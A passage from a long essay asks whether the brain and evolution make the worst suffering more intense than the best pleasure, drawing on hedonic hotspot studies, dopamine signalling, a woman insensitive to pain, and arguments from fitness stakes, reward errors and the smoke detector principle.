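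The most recently reported hedonic hotspot is in the olfactory tubercle, a structure next to the nucleus accumbens that receives signals about smell. For *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, Murata and Berridge (2026) injected 13 rats there with three drugs on different days. A drug that mimics the brain's own opioids increased the number of "liking" reactions by 73 percent compared with a dummy injection. Orexin, a chemical messenger involved in appetite, increased it by 83 percent, and muscimol, which quietens neurons, by 98 percent. In other rats, injecting the opioid drug a millimetre or two to the side, in what Murata and Berridge call a coldspot, reduced the number by 39 percent.

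None of the drugs produced "liking" reactions before the sugar water arrived. The hotspot amplified a pleasure that already had a cause, whereas exciting the anterior cingulate made rats avoid a place without any painful stimulus. The two experiments measured different things, so they may not show that the brain can generate suffering without a stimulus more easily than pleasure. Rats will also work for injections of addictive drugs into the olfactory tubercle, which is closer to the opposite of avoiding a place than "liking" reactions are.

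Hotspots appear to work only together. When researchers stimulate one and suppress another, "liking" does not increase. Berridge describes the circuit as small and fragile, and suggests this may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer in life than intense desires.

Most hotspots can amplify pleasure but aren't necessary for it. The ventral pallidum seems to be the exception. According to *Can they Feel?*, an article on pain and pleasure in patients who are conscious but can't respond, it is the only hotspot whose destruction removes normal sensory pleasure in rodents, and people with damage there have reported losing the ability to enjoy things. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obesity* adds that when researchers kill or silence cells in the ventral pallidum in animals, even sweet tastes provoke aversive reactions. Shriver says that patients with damage to the affective pain pathway stop minding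 pain, but he doesn't report that any of them came to enjoy it.

This could mean that pleasure depends on a small area of tissue while displeasure has more backup. It doesn't mean that pleasure is weaker when that tissue is working. A cubic centimetre of brain contains many millions of neurons, and nobody knows how many are needed to produce a given amount of feeling.

The brain systems for pain and pleasure partly overlap. Shriver cites a review by Leknes and Tracey that lists 16 regions active in scans during both pleasure and pain. Scans don't show whether a region is exciting or inhibiting other cells, or whether the feeling depends on it. The insula, for instance, contains a hotspot and a coldspot, and damage to it can cause pain asymbolia.

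### Wanting and liking

In the nucleus accumbens, the same opioid drug triples "liking" reactions in one small area and reduces them in another. Yet according to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, rats ate two to eight times as much as usual wherever researchers injected the drug in the medial shell, the inner part of the nucleus accumbens. The drug made the rats want more food even where it made them enjoy the taste less.

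Berridge calls this kind of motivation "wanting". It depends on dopamine, a chemical messenger, and often starts when an animal encounters a cue for a reward. It also explains why rats in a 1950s experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner repeatedly pressed a lever to send a current into their own brains. Olds first thought the current felt good, according to *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction*. But later researchers found that unprompted stimulation through the same electrodes made rats start eating, drinking, mating or caring for young. It's unclear why the current would also have made them hungry if it had simply given them intense pleasure.

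Electrodes had similar effects in people. Some psychiatric patients pressed a button to stimulate themselves, and the current gave them sudden sexual urges or an urge to drink. Berridge describes two more recent patients who received electrodes as treatment. One woman fell in love with two neurologists, according to her case report, and tried to kiss people. A man in Cologne decided to visit the cathedral and did so the day after his operation. Neither report describes a pleasure comparable to that of the ecstatic seizures some people with epilepsy have.

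Wanting can also exceed liking without electrodes. People addicted to cocaine have worked for doses too small for them to feel, and some patients who take dopamine drugs for Parkinson's disease develop compulsions without enjoying the results more than before. Conversely, many people with schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease rate the taste of ice cream as highly as other people do but make little effort to get such pleasures.

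The effort an animal or person makes for a reward is poor evidence of how good the reward feels. A rat that presses a lever thousands of times might be feeling the most pleasure a rat can feel, or very little.

Shriver argues that pleasure can occur without any desire for it to continue, whereas nobody can suffer without some desire for the suffering to stop. He infers that the two are different kinds of experience and may not count towards well-being in the same way. Part of his evidence is that the anterior cingulate and the insula seem to handle both the unpleasantness of pain and the motivation to avoid it.

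The animal evidence for this is weaker than it looks. When rats stop avoiding a painful place, researchers infer that the pain no longer bothers them. Because the experiment measures unpleasantness by avoidance, it could never show one without the other. Research on pleasure measures liking separately, by facial reactions. Berridge also describes a negative counterpart to "wanting", a "fearful salience" that makes things seem threatening. Many sites in the nucleus accumbens can produce either one, depending on the surroundings, which suggests that dread might sometimes exceed displeasure, as craving can exceed pleasure. Even if Shriver is right, a tighter link between suffering and desire would not make suffering more intense.

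### Dopamine's limited downward range

Many dopamine neurons change their firing rate in proportion to a prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. If a monkey expects a reward of 0.6 and gets 1, the error is +0.4 and the neurons fire faster. If it gets nothing, the error is −0.6 and they slow down. Once the monkey has learned that a tone precedes juice, the neurons fire in a burst at the tone instead of when the juice arrives.

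At rest, these neurons fire roughly five times a second, and in a burst they can exceed 20. Their firing rate can therefore rise by 15 or more but fall by only about five, because it can't go below zero. This appears to conflict with the idea that the brain signals bad events more strongly than good ones.

Dopamine tracks surprise and "wanting" more than pleasure, so a limited fall in its signal doesn't imply limited suffering. A pause in dopamine firing can also last longer when the disappointment is greater, and the cells that receive the signal may react more strongly to a small fall than to a small rise. Some dopamine neurons respond to unpleasant events as well as rewards. In crickets, octopamine, a relative of noradrenaline, carries the reward signal and dopamine carries the punishment signal.

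The lateral habenula, a small structure near the centre of the brain, also carries negative signals. It becomes more active after punishments and disappointments and suppresses dopamine neurons. Researchers have proposed that serotonin and noradrenaline signal punishment in mammals too, but they understand these signals less well than the dopamine signal for reward.

On his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik quotes a 2002 paper by Daw, Kakade and Dayan, who note that using two opposed systems gets around "the absence of negative firing rates". He adds that two systems would save energy. Suppose an animal has seven neutral seconds, one pleasant second and two painful ones. A single group of neurons that signalled pleasure by firing faster and pain by firing slower would need a high resting rate, say 50 spikes a second, so that it could slow down. If it fired at 100 spikes a second during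 the pleasure and stopped during the pain, each neuron would fire 450 times. If pleasure and pain had separate groups, each firing at 50 spikes a second during its own events and otherwise silent, one neuron from each group would together fire 150 times.

Separate systems also remove the limit that silence puts on pain. The single group can signal pain only by slowing from its resting rate to silence, a drop of 50, whereas a group devoted to pain could fire at up to its maximum of 100. The strongest pain would then depend on how many neurons the group has, how fast they can fire and how the rest of the brain responds to them. The same would be true of pleasure. Nobody has measured these quantities well enough to say whether the maximum is higher for pain or for pleasure.

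### How pleasures and pains fade

Few pleasures stay at their peak. Food tastes best to a hungry animal, and coolness feels best to someone who is hot, so meeting the need takes away much of the pleasure. Physiologists call this dependence on bodily state alliesthesia. A change in bodily state can even make a bad taste good. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but when they lack salt they want it, and neurons in the ventral pallidum respond to it as they normally do to sugar.

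Pain from an injury such as a broken ankle has no equivalent of satiety. It often lasts until the tissue heals, and inflammation can make it worse in the meantime. Similarly, a traumatic event may leave someone more distressed by the next one. By contrast, repeated use of a drug can sensitise "wanting" without increasing "liking".

Some pains do fade, however. People get used to a tight shoe or a cold swimming pool, and both comfort and hardship come to seem normal with time. Direct comparisons of how quickly pleasure and pain fade are scarce, because researchers would need to match the two in strength and keep their causes constant. Severe pains tend to outlast intense pleasures, but it isn't clear how much of the difference arises because people adapt to pain more slowly and how much because its causes last longer.

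The psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed a general mechanism for adaptation in the 1970s. In their opponent-process theory, any strong feeling triggers a slower, opposite reaction that grows with repetition and outlasts the original cause. Suppose a drug produces a pleasure of 10 and an opposing reaction of 2. The user feels +8, then −2 as the drug wears off. After a year of use, the opposing reaction has grown to 8, so the user feels +2 and then −8. The theory also applies to bad feelings. A first parachute jump may bring terror followed by mild relief, and the fiftieth may bring slight nerves followed by elation.

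The mechanism is symmetric, so it gives no reason to expect suffering to be stronger than pleasure. It does mean that someone's recent history affects which feelings seem strongest. The heavy drug user's worst state is four times as far from neutral as their best, while the reverse is true for a new user of the same drug.

Berridge doubts some researchers' view that opponent processes explain addiction, because addiction often persists long after withdrawal has ended. Heavy users have fewer dopamine receptors of one type, but he thinks that this is probably a result of taking drugs, not the original cause of addiction, and that it doesn't reduce pleasure. Repeated pleasures might still weaken for other reasons.

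### People who feel almost no pain

Some people can't feel pain because they inherited a mutation that disables the sodium channel Nav1.7. Other mutations in the same gene make the channel too active and cause attacks of burning pain. Small genetic changes can therefore either prevent pain or cause it. According to a review cited by Rethink Priorities, people born unable to feel pain almost always die young, because they don't notice or protect their injuries.

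A Scottish woman called Jo Cameron feels unusually little pain. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes how doctors noticed this when she was 66 and needed only paracetamol after a thumb operation that is normally very painful. She rated her pain afterwards at 0 out of 10, and her highest rating after a hip replacement the year before had been 1. She often burned herself and noticed only from the smell, and very hot chilli peppers gave her a "pleasant glow".

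She also seemed to feel little fear or sadness. At 70 she scored 0, the lowest possible score, on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. But these questionnaires cover the previous two weeks, so they don't measure how bad her worst grief has been. She also reported long-standing memory lapses, such as losing words mid-sentence.

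Habib and colleagues traced her condition to two genetic changes that together reduce the activity of the enzyme FAAH. One is a common variant of the FAAH gene, and the other is a rare deletion near it. FAAH breaks down anandamide, a substance in the body that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained about 70 percent more anandamide than the blood of four other people. Her son, who has the deletion but not the common variant, is partly insensitive to pain.

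The common variant affects pain on its own. *FAAH rs324420 Polymorphism* reports that among about 900 women having breast cancer surgery, the 72 with two copies of the variant were less sensitive to cold pain than the others. The variant may therefore partly explain ordinary differences in pain sensitivity between people.

Later research suggests that Cameron's painlessness may have more than one cause. When Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues reproduced the deletion in human cells (*Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, 2023), the activity of the FAAH gene fell by about half. But in skin cells from Cameron herself, 1,145 genes were at least twice or at most half as active as in other women's cells. One of the less active genes makes a protein that removes the body's own opioids, so its lower activity might contribute to her painlessness.

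Reducing FAAH alone has much weaker effects. Mice without the FAAH gene feel less pain but still feel some, and a drug that blocks the enzyme failed to relieve osteoarthritis of the knee in a large trial. NeuRA (2026), an Australian research institute, reported in June that attempts to treat psychiatric disorders by raising anandamide were not yet working either.

Cameron's life shows that a person can function with far less pain and anxiety than most people have. She married, raised two children, and, according to Smithsonian Magazine, did not realise she was unusual until she was 65. Most humans therefore have a wider range of suffering than they need to live, at least in a country with hospitals.

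Her case is weaker evidence about other environments. Her hip and thumb joints had badly deteriorated without hurting her, and burns or fractures could have killed her in a place without medicine. She is also only one person, and doctors found her because she lived long enough to need surgery. Others with the same mutations may have died young, although Habib and colleagues think that more such people are probably alive and undiagnosed. Her ability to function therefore doesn't show that natural selection would favour a mind like hers.

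Nobody has reported how intense her best pleasures are. If they are normal, her best states may lie further from neutral than her worst, but if whatever dulls her pain also dulls her pleasure, her range may just be narrower. Habib and colleagues describe her as talkative, happy and optimistic, which is some evidence against a general dulling.

### Peak intensity and ease of triggering

Cameron's case and the effects of brain damage are the most direct evidence about peak intensity. Surgery and burns are strong stimuli, so when they cause almost no pain, the most likely explanation is that *M*, the maximum pain, is lower than usual, although a very large increase in *K* could have the same effect. Patients who stop minding pain after cingulate damage, or lose pleasure after damage to the ventral pallidum, provide similar evidence. These cases show that injuries and mutations can lower each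 maximum, but they don't show which maximum is higher in an ordinary brain.

Dedicated nerve endings and sensitisation affect how easily pain starts. Strong pleasure requires hotspots to act together, which affects how easily it starts. Adaptation mostly affects how long a feeling lasts and where neutral lies. The limits on dopamine firing concern learning and motivation. All of these mechanisms could make bad states more common or longer-lasting without making the worst of them stronger than the best pleasure.

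Drugs in a hotspot could increase "liking" by raising the maximum response, *M*, or by lowering *K*, the sugar concentration that produces half the maximum. Murata and Berridge used a weak sugar solution, 1 percent, to leave room for "liking" to rise. If *M* is 10 and *K* is 9 percent, this solution produces a response of 1. Halving *K* would raise the response to 1.8, and doubling *M* would raise it to 2, so the observed increases of 73 to 98 percent fit either explanation. With a 27 percent solution, the response would start at 7.5. Halving *K* would raise it only to 8.6, while doubling *M* would raise it to 15. If the drugs still doubled the response to very sweet water, that would be good evidence that a rat's brain can produce more pleasure than its usual maximum. Researchers would then need to do the same for disgust, and find a way to compare the paw licks that indicate "liking" with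 the gapes that indicate disgust.

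## Why natural selection might make the worst pain stronger than the best pleasure

Neuroscientists have not shown whether the brain can produce more pain than pleasure, but evolution gives a reason to expect that it can. An animal loses far more reproduction by dying than it gains from one sex act, an argument that Tomasik credits to Shulman. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) mentions this argument only to warn readers against applying it to matter arranged purely to produce pleasure or pain.

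Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- One event can destroy all of an animal's future reproduction.
- No single event can add as much.
- The strength of a feeling matches the fitness at stake in the event that causes it.
- Therefore, the worst feeling is stronger than the best one.

Suppose a male hare can expect to father four more surviving offspring. If an eagle kills him, he loses all four. If he finds an extra mate, and one such mating in ten produces a surviving offspring, he gains 0.1 on average. The loss is 40 times the gain, so if feelings are proportional to changes in fitness, the eagle's attack feels 40 times as bad as the mating feels good.

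The figure of 40 depends heavily on the assumption that feelings are proportional to the stakes. If feelings grew only with the square root of the stakes, the attack would feel about six times as bad as the mating feels good. The direction of the asymmetry is more certain, because any rule that gives stronger feelings to larger stakes and treats gains and losses alike makes the attack feel worse than the mating feels good.

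### Good or bad compared with what

A hare that escapes the eagle will have four more offspring than one that doesn't, so the gain from escaping exactly equals the loss from dying. Calling death a huge loss and escape merely neutral requires a baseline, which natural selection doesn't obviously provide. It favours hares that strongly prefer escape to death, and that preference is the same whether death is at −4 and escape at 0 or death is at 0 and escape at +4. The same problem arose with Tomasik's reward agent, whose choices didn't reveal where its zero was.

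The most natural baseline is whatever the animal normally expects. Most hares survive most mornings, so survival feels ordinary and death is a disaster. But if the baseline is an expectation, gains and losses relative to it must cancel out over time, so very bad events have to be rare. Suppose a hare regularly crosses a field where he meets either a mate, which adds 0.1 to his expected number of offspring, or an eagle, which kills him and so removes the four offspring he expected. If the eagle kills him on one crossing in 41, the 40 gains of 0.1 add up to 4, the same as the single loss. If the eagle were more dangerous than that, he could no longer expect four offspring, and the baseline would be lower.

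More generally, let *p* be the risk of dying on a crossing and *X* the number of offspring he can expect if he survives. Before the crossing he expects (1 − *p*)*X*, which is what he loses by dying. Surviving raises his expectation to *X*, a gain of *pX*. The loss divided by the gain is (1 − *p*)/*p*. In the table, the expectation before the crossing is always four and the risk varies.

| Risk of death | Loss from dying | Gain from surviving | Loss divided by gain |
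|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 41 | 4 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 1 in 10 | 4 | 0.44 | 9 |
| 1 in 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 9 in 10 | 4 | 36 | 0.11 |

With an expected baseline, the fitness argument gives no reason to think that suffering outweighs happiness over a whole life, or across all the hares in a population. But it still implies that the worst feelings are stronger than the best ones whenever an animal is more likely to survive an event than to die in it. The baseline objection is therefore a good reply to the claim that evolution makes most lives miserable, but not to the claim that the peaks are unequal.

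The ratio also depends on how much time a feeling covers. Suppose one fish larva in a thousand reaches adulthood. If its whole youth is a single gamble, surviving departs from expectation far more than dying does, so the best feeling should be stronger than the worst. But about the same odds result from a 10 percent risk of dying each day for 66 days, and over a single day, dying departs from expectation nine times as much as surviving does. Pain and pleasure mostly respond to what happens within seconds or minutes, so the shorter periods seem the better guide, and they favour stronger pain.

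It isn't clear that feelings follow expectations. Someone who has known about a dental appointment for months may still find it awful, even if it goes better than expected. Natural selection may instead have set the baseline to suit the conditions in which the species evolved. People have since changed those conditions mostly in ways they like, with less illness, cold and hard labour, so they might now feel more joy than suffering. One possible reason for having a baseline at all is that strong feelings use energy, so an animal saves energy if its most common states feel neutral. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng built this idea into a formal model.

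### Animals that win big

Magnus Vinding, who argues that ethics should give priority to reducing suffering, examines the fitness argument in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*. His opponents use the argument to explain away the intuition that suffering matters more than happiness, so he has a reason to look for weak points. One is that a few individuals have enormous numbers of offspring. An average man may differ more in fitness from a powerful man with dozens of children than from a dead man.

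Vinding is not wholly convinced by this objection, and his answer is good. A man who has dozens of children has them through many sexual encounters, each of which adds only a little to the number he can expect, whereas he loses all his future children at once if he dies. Power makes the imbalance worse, because a ruler who can expect 100 more children loses 100 by dying but may gain no more from one sexual encounter than anyone else does.

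His answer works less well where one event can lead to many matings. Among elephant seals, a few males father most of the pups on a beach. Suppose that a male who can expect to father two more pups wins a fight that raises that number to 40, after allowing for the need to defend his position later. He has gained 38 pups, while dying in the fight would have lost him two. If the strength of feelings were proportional to the number of pups gained or lost, the joy of winning would be 19 times as strong as the pain of a fatal wound.

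The claim that no single event can add as much as death takes away is therefore true of most animals most of the time, but not of all of them. Whether it holds also depends on age. An old animal that expects only 0.2 more offspring loses just twice as much by dying as it would gain from a mating worth 0.1. If feelings are finely matched to what each individual stands to lose, its pains should have faded almost to the strength of its pleasures. Yet old people can suffer terribly. A defender of the argument could reply that old people still help their grandchildren, or that evolution sets the strength of pain for the typical member of a species, not for each individual. The second reply is plausible, but it would also apply to the victorious seal, whose joy might be no greater than an ordinary male's.

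### Whether feelings match the stakes

The strength of pain doesn't match the fitness lost. Every way of dying costs an animal the rest of its offspring, but as Tomasik points out on Reducing Suffering, burning to death feels much worse than freezing to death, which feels much worse than dying of a heart attack in one's sleep. Breathing pure nitrogen kills people painlessly because our ancestors rarely encountered air without oxygen. Burrowing mammals, which encountered such air more often, find breathing nitrogen painful.

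Tomasik suggests that pain mostly guards against damage, while fear guards against death. Fire does more harm per second than almost anything else an animal can touch, so burns have to hurt enough to make the animal pull away at once. Cold does harm more slowly, and an animal that found it unbearable would never hunt in the snow. Once an injury is fatal, pain can no longer affect how many offspring the animal has, so natural selection doesn't make that pain milder.

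An animal can learn from an injury, or benefit from pulling away, only if it survives. The relevant loss for pain is therefore that of a serious but survivable wound. If such a wound reduces the hare's expected offspring from four to three, the loss is 10 times the gain from the mating, compared with 40 times for death. Fear comes before the injury, so it is a better candidate for a feeling that matches the full loss from death.

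In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), Yuji Kanagawa and Kenji Doya tested something close to this by simulating prey that search for food while predators hunt them. Each animal learns by reinforcement, trying things out and repeating whatever brings it the most reward. Parents pass on, with small random changes, a set of reward weights that determine how good or bad it is to eat, to move, or to see prey or a predator. The simulation does not specify in advance that seeing a predator is bad.

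In three of the five main runs, most prey evolved to find the sight of predators punishing, as the fitness argument predicts. The punishment also became stronger when Kanagawa and Doya gave the predators larger mouths, which made them better hunters. But in the other two runs, most prey evolved to be attracted to predators and strongly attracted to each other. They may have relied on grouping together instead of escaping individually.

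Kanagawa and Doya also replaced the predators with pits. An agent that fell into one lost 10 units of energy, which was serious because it needed 20 to 30 to reproduce, though some agents survived three or four falls. Many agents died in the pits, yet agents evolved to find them attractive in all five reported runs, probably because uneaten food collected around the pits.

The weights are numbers in a program, and there is no reason to think the agents felt anything. But the results show that inherited rewards needn't match the damage an object does. They also reflect what usually comes with the object, such as food, and whether the animal has another way to stay safe. The simulation has no reward or punishment for dying. A captured agent disappears, and whatever kept its relatives away from predators worked before they were caught.

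Vinding questions the assumption that pain drives animals to avoid losses and pleasure drives them to seek gains. Uncomfortable needs might drive both. On this view, a hungry man eats to end his hunger, a lonely man looks for company to end his loneliness, and success brings relief. The need to avoid death might still feel stronger than the need for a mate, but there would be no positive pleasure for either to exceed. Vinding links this to the Epicurean idea that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure.

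If he is right, the intensity asymmetry is true almost by definition, because the best possible state is neutral. His account fits hunger and drug cravings well but other pleasures badly. A song on the radio can delight someone who felt no need for music, and rats show signs of enjoying sugar water that an experimenter puts in their mouths unasked. Tomasik notes that people seek out music but don't seek out mild headaches, even though they welcome relief from a headache. A committed Epicurean could reply that the listener was slightly bored without knowing it, but then it is hard to see what experience could count against the theory.

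Tomasik also suggests why animals might need both pain and pleasure. It is simpler to keep an animal away from fire by making fire painful than by making everything else more pleasant, and simpler to draw it to food by making food pleasant than by making everything else painful. This explanation doesn't imply that either feeling is stronger.

### Pleasures that animals could exploit

In *Hedonic asymmetries* (2020), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on the size of the stakes. Christiano imagines someone building a learner that seeks reward, and considers what happens if the rewards are sometimes wrong. A reward that is too low makes the learner avoid something harmless or useful, which usually does little harm because the learner can do something else. A reward that is too high is much more dangerous, because the learner will seek it out again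 and again.

Suppose a bird can eat ten kinds of berry, worth from 1 to 10 units of fitness. If the best kind has no taste, the bird eats the second best and loses one unit per meal. Suppose instead that an eleventh kind is worth nothing but tastes better than all the others. The bird eats only that kind and loses ten units per meal. It has no reason to stop, because every other berry tastes worse.

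Several experiments on artificial learners support this premise. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) reports that learners did fairly well when some successes were randomly counted as failures, and much worse when some failures were randomly counted as successes. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) studied models that learn from rewards they assign to themselves, and found that too much reward did far more damage than too little when the total amount of error was the same. Correcting every reward that was wrongly low brought the final accuracy to 74.8 percent, and correcting only some of those that were wrongly high brought it higher.

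A theorem in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) shows why. A program generates many answers, a fallible checker marks each one right or wrong, and the program picks one that the checker has approved. If a fraction *p* of the answers are right, and the checker approves a fraction *α* of the wrong ones and all of the right ones, then with very many answers the chance of picking a right one approaches

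*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*α*)

If 20 percent of the answers are right and the checker approves 10 percent of the wrong ones, the chance of ending up with a right answer is about 71 percent, and generating more answers doesn't raise it. If the checker instead rejects half of the right answers but never approves a wrong one, the search takes longer, but 50 answers are enough to raise the chance above 99 percent.

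Christiano makes an exception to the asymmetry for cases in which the wrongly punished behaviour is the only way to a good outcome. An animal that found mating disgusting, for example, would leave no offspring, however well it did everything else. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that some reward errors are harmless to a learner and a few even help. An error can be harmless, for instance, if it concerns something the learner hardly ever does to begin with. This may be why human brains are so vulnerable to heroin. Our distant ancestors could not inject it, so its false reward did them no harm.

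A commenter on Christiano's post added that the result depends on which outcomes are available. If there are many ways to do fairly well and a few ways to meet disaster, rewards that are too high are the greater danger. If there are many ways to win a little and very few ways to win a lot, rewards that are too low may be the greater danger, because the learner misses the big wins. The hare is in the first situation, and the male elephant seal is closer to the second.

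Christiano concludes that natural selection gave animals defences against pleasures that come too easily. Over hundreds of millions of years, animals found ways to feel good without doing anything useful, and those that kept using them left fewer descendants. Animals alive today get bored and grow used to what they have, and humans also dislike the idea of pleasures that seem meaningless. Animals didn't search for ways to feel terrible, so there was no similar pressure to prevent extreme pain. A torturer can therefore cause extreme pain without facing the kind of defences that hinder someone trying to create lasting bliss.

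Christiano's mechanism explains very well why pleasures fade and why bliss is hard to arrange, but it is less clear that it explains why the best pleasure would be weaker than the worst pain. A pleasure can be intense without being open to abuse if, like orgasm, it starts only at the right moment and soon ends. But the more pleasure a brain can produce, the more harm the animal would suffer if some plant or habit triggered that pleasure by mistake. The mechanism therefore predicts strict limits on when and for how long animals feel intense pleasure, and perhaps a somewhat lower maximum as well. Christiano thinks selection could conceivably have made it impossible for any outcome to be as good as the worst outcomes are bad. He considers this unlikely, because the defences against abusing pleasure only had to stop our ancestors, not people who deliberately try to get past them.

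He adds his argument to two others that he also thinks are correct. One is the fitness argument, and the other is that a random event is more likely to hurt an animal than help it, because killing or maiming an animal is easier than improving its life. Gwern, a commenter on Shulman's post, makes a similar point, adding that pain is easy to cause by stimulating nerves in the skin, whereas pleasure is hard to cause at all. Shulman replies that selection explains this difference too. Heat and pressure on one patch of skin reliably indicate damage, so connecting pain directly to them was useful, but no equally simple sign indicates that life is going well. Both points concern how easily pain and pleasure start, not how strong they can become.

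### Why pain might exceed what is useful

Christiano's mechanism removes a limit on pain but doesn't explain why pain would become extreme. One commenter suggested that if severe and extreme pain make an animal pull its foot from the fire equally fast, selection wouldn't favour the milder one, and might even favour the extreme one as a safety margin.

*An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders* (Nesse and Schulkin, 2019) reports that some genetic variants cause two- to threefold differences in pain sensitivity. Suppose a burn has to feel like at least a 5 for an animal to react properly, and the most sensitive animals feel three times as much pain as the least sensitive. If the least sensitive animals feel a 5, the most sensitive feel a 15. Ten of those points do nothing useful, but they harm survival much less than lower sensitivity across the population would, since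 some animals would then leave their feet in the fire.

Other commenters on the post objected that there must be a limit. Once pain takes up all of an animal's attention, more pain can't make it try harder to escape. Pain that leaves the animal unable to move is worse than useless. If such pain reduced fitness, selection should have prevented it.

Commenters suggested several reasons why evolution might not have limited the strongest pains. A mutation that capped them might also weaken the milder pains that an animal needs every day. A wild animal that has lost a leg usually dies whatever it feels, so disabling pain makes little difference to its survival. People invented torture too recently for evolution to respond. Jo Cameron's case fits the first reason, because the condition that spared her pain after surgery also stopped her from noticing when she was burning herself.

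The body can, however, limit pain for a short time. Nesse and Schulkin describe how endorphins, the body's own opioids, reduce sensitivity to pain in severe danger, when an animal has to act despite its wounds. A soldier may not notice a bullet wound until the fighting is over. Selection has therefore reduced disabling pain in at least some situations where it would have been fatal. Such pain remains in situations where the animal can safely lie still or would die anyway. This is a large category, and it probably includes many of the worst pains people report, such as cluster headaches.

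Overwhelming pleasure would distract a healthy animal that still has most of its offspring ahead of it, and make it easy prey. Overwhelming pain mostly strikes an animal that is already badly hurt and so probably has fewer future offspring to lose. Selection should therefore limit excess pleasure more strictly than excess pain. This is a better reason than Christiano's account of boredom to expect the worst pain to be stronger than the best pleasure, though nobody has measured how much either excess reduces reproduction.

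### The smoke detector principle

A smoke detector that goes off whenever someone burns the toast is annoying, but a less sensitive one might miss a real fire. The evolutionary psychiatrist Randolph Nesse argues that bodily defences such as pain, fear, coughing and vomiting follow the same logic, which he calls the smoke detector principle. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, puts it as a rule. If a defence gives complete protection, an animal does best to use it whenever

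*p* > *C*ᵣ / *C*ₐ

where *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *C*ᵣ is the cost of responding and *C*ₐ is the cost of not responding if the danger is real.

In his example, an animal uses 100 calories to run from a noise and loses 10,000 if it fails to run from a lion, so it should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 percent. If it hears 100 noises that each have a 1 percent chance of being a lion, it uses 10,000 calories by running every time and loses the same amount on average by staying put, because one noise will be a lion. If the chance is 2 percent, staying put loses it 20,000 on average. In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (Nesse, 2005), an impala uses 300 kilocalories to run and avoids an average loss of 300,000 if there is a predator, so it should run if the chance of a predator is above one in a thousand.

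Nesse concludes that 99 percent of the responses in the lion example will be false alarms. That is true only of noises right at the threshold. A loud growl is much more likely to come from a lion, so fewer than 99 percent of all the animal's escapes will be false alarms. Still, most will be if faint noises are far more common than growls. Nesse recalls in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry* that he couldn't at first believe his own calculations.

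The principle is a good explanation of why people suffer so much needless pain and anxiety. Nesse and Schulkin argue that too much pain generally harms fitness less than too little, because doctors can often block pain safely, while people born unable to feel it die early. Blocking pain isn't always safe, since people with osteoarthritis who take anti-inflammatory drugs tend to damage their joints faster. The harm from false alarms is also small only when measured by fitness. When an impala runs from a rustling leaf, that measure includes the 300 kilocalories it loses but not its terror.

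But the rule only determines when an alarm goes off. The threshold would be the same whether panic were mildly unpleasant or the worst feeling an animal could have, as long as running away had the same downsides and worked equally well. Nesse adds that responses that come in degrees, such as fever or cough, will often be more intense than the situation requires. This could make a small wound hurt as much as a large one should, but it doesn't raise the maximum pain a wound can cause. The smoke detector principle therefore lowers *K* in the formula for sensitivity and peak intensity, but leaves the maximum, *M*, unchanged.

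Natural selection favours whichever mistake does less harm, so it does not always favour bad feelings. If approaching a possible mate uses 100 calories and a mating is worth 10,000, an animal should try whenever its chance is above 1 percent, even if most of its attempts fail. The same rule that makes animals fearful of rustling leaves can make them hopeful about poor prospects, though this hope may be closer to "wanting" than to pleasure.

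### Observations that could separate the explanations

The evolutionary arguments make different predictions about how strong feelings are and how often they occur.

| Explanation | Is the worst pain stronger than the best pleasure? | Are bad states more common? |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings match fitness stakes | Yes, often by a large factor | No, if the baseline is what the animal expects |
| Wrongly high rewards are costly | Perhaps, by a modest factor | Intense pleasures are rare and fade quickly |
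| Excess pain costs selection little | Yes, by an unknown factor | No prediction |
| False alarms are cheap | No prediction | Yes, especially fear and mild pain |

One way to separate the two explanations is to see how the gap between pain and pleasure changes as the causes become stronger and less ambiguous. If only the smoke detector principle is at work, bad feelings should exceed good ones most when the signs are faint, such as a slight ache or a strange noise, and the gap should shrink for unmistakable events, such as a broken leg or the birth of a healthy child. If the peaks themselves are unequal, the gap should persist or grow. The trade-offs that Caviola and colleagues collected are weak evidence for unequal peaks, since people wanted a larger majority of happy lives when the imagined feelings were extreme.

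Comparing species would be a better test of the claim that feelings match fitness stakes. If the claim is true, intense pleasure should be stronger in species where one success can lead to dozens of offspring, especially in males that fight for harems, such as elephant seals. Animals can't report their feelings, but researchers could measure how much pain or hunger they will put up with for a reward, and compare closely related species with different mating systems. However, the effort an animal puts in is a poor guide to how much it enjoys the reward.

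If Christiano is right that the brain can produce strong pleasure but restricts access to it, drugs and seizures that act directly on the brain should produce pleasures well beyond the ordinary, and the same brain should stop responding if the trigger is repeated. The few reports of ecstatic seizures and of MDMA fit this. If people who had experienced both such a pleasure and severe pain judged them equally far from neutral, the likely explanation would be that evolution has mostly limited access to pleasure. If they judged even these pleasures much weaker than the pain, it would be more likely that selection has given the brain a lower maximum for pleasure than for pain.

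## Models of how evolution divides a budget between suffering and enjoyment

The argument from fitness stakes starts from how much an event changes an animal's chances of reproducing. Ng (1995), in *Towards Welfare Biology*, started instead from the resources an animal needs to produce a feeling. He concluded that wild animals suffer more in total than they enjoy, a result that writers on animal ethics have often cited. But his proof contained a mistake, and in the corrected model either suffering or enjoyment can be greater in total. The same equations also bear on the intensity asymmetry, though not in the direction most people would expect.

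### Why animals would suffer at all

Ng asks why starving feels bad and not just less good than eating. A hungry animal would still look for food if starving were mildly pleasant and eating were much more pleasant. He answers that feelings use energy and tissue, and that each extra unit uses more than the one before.

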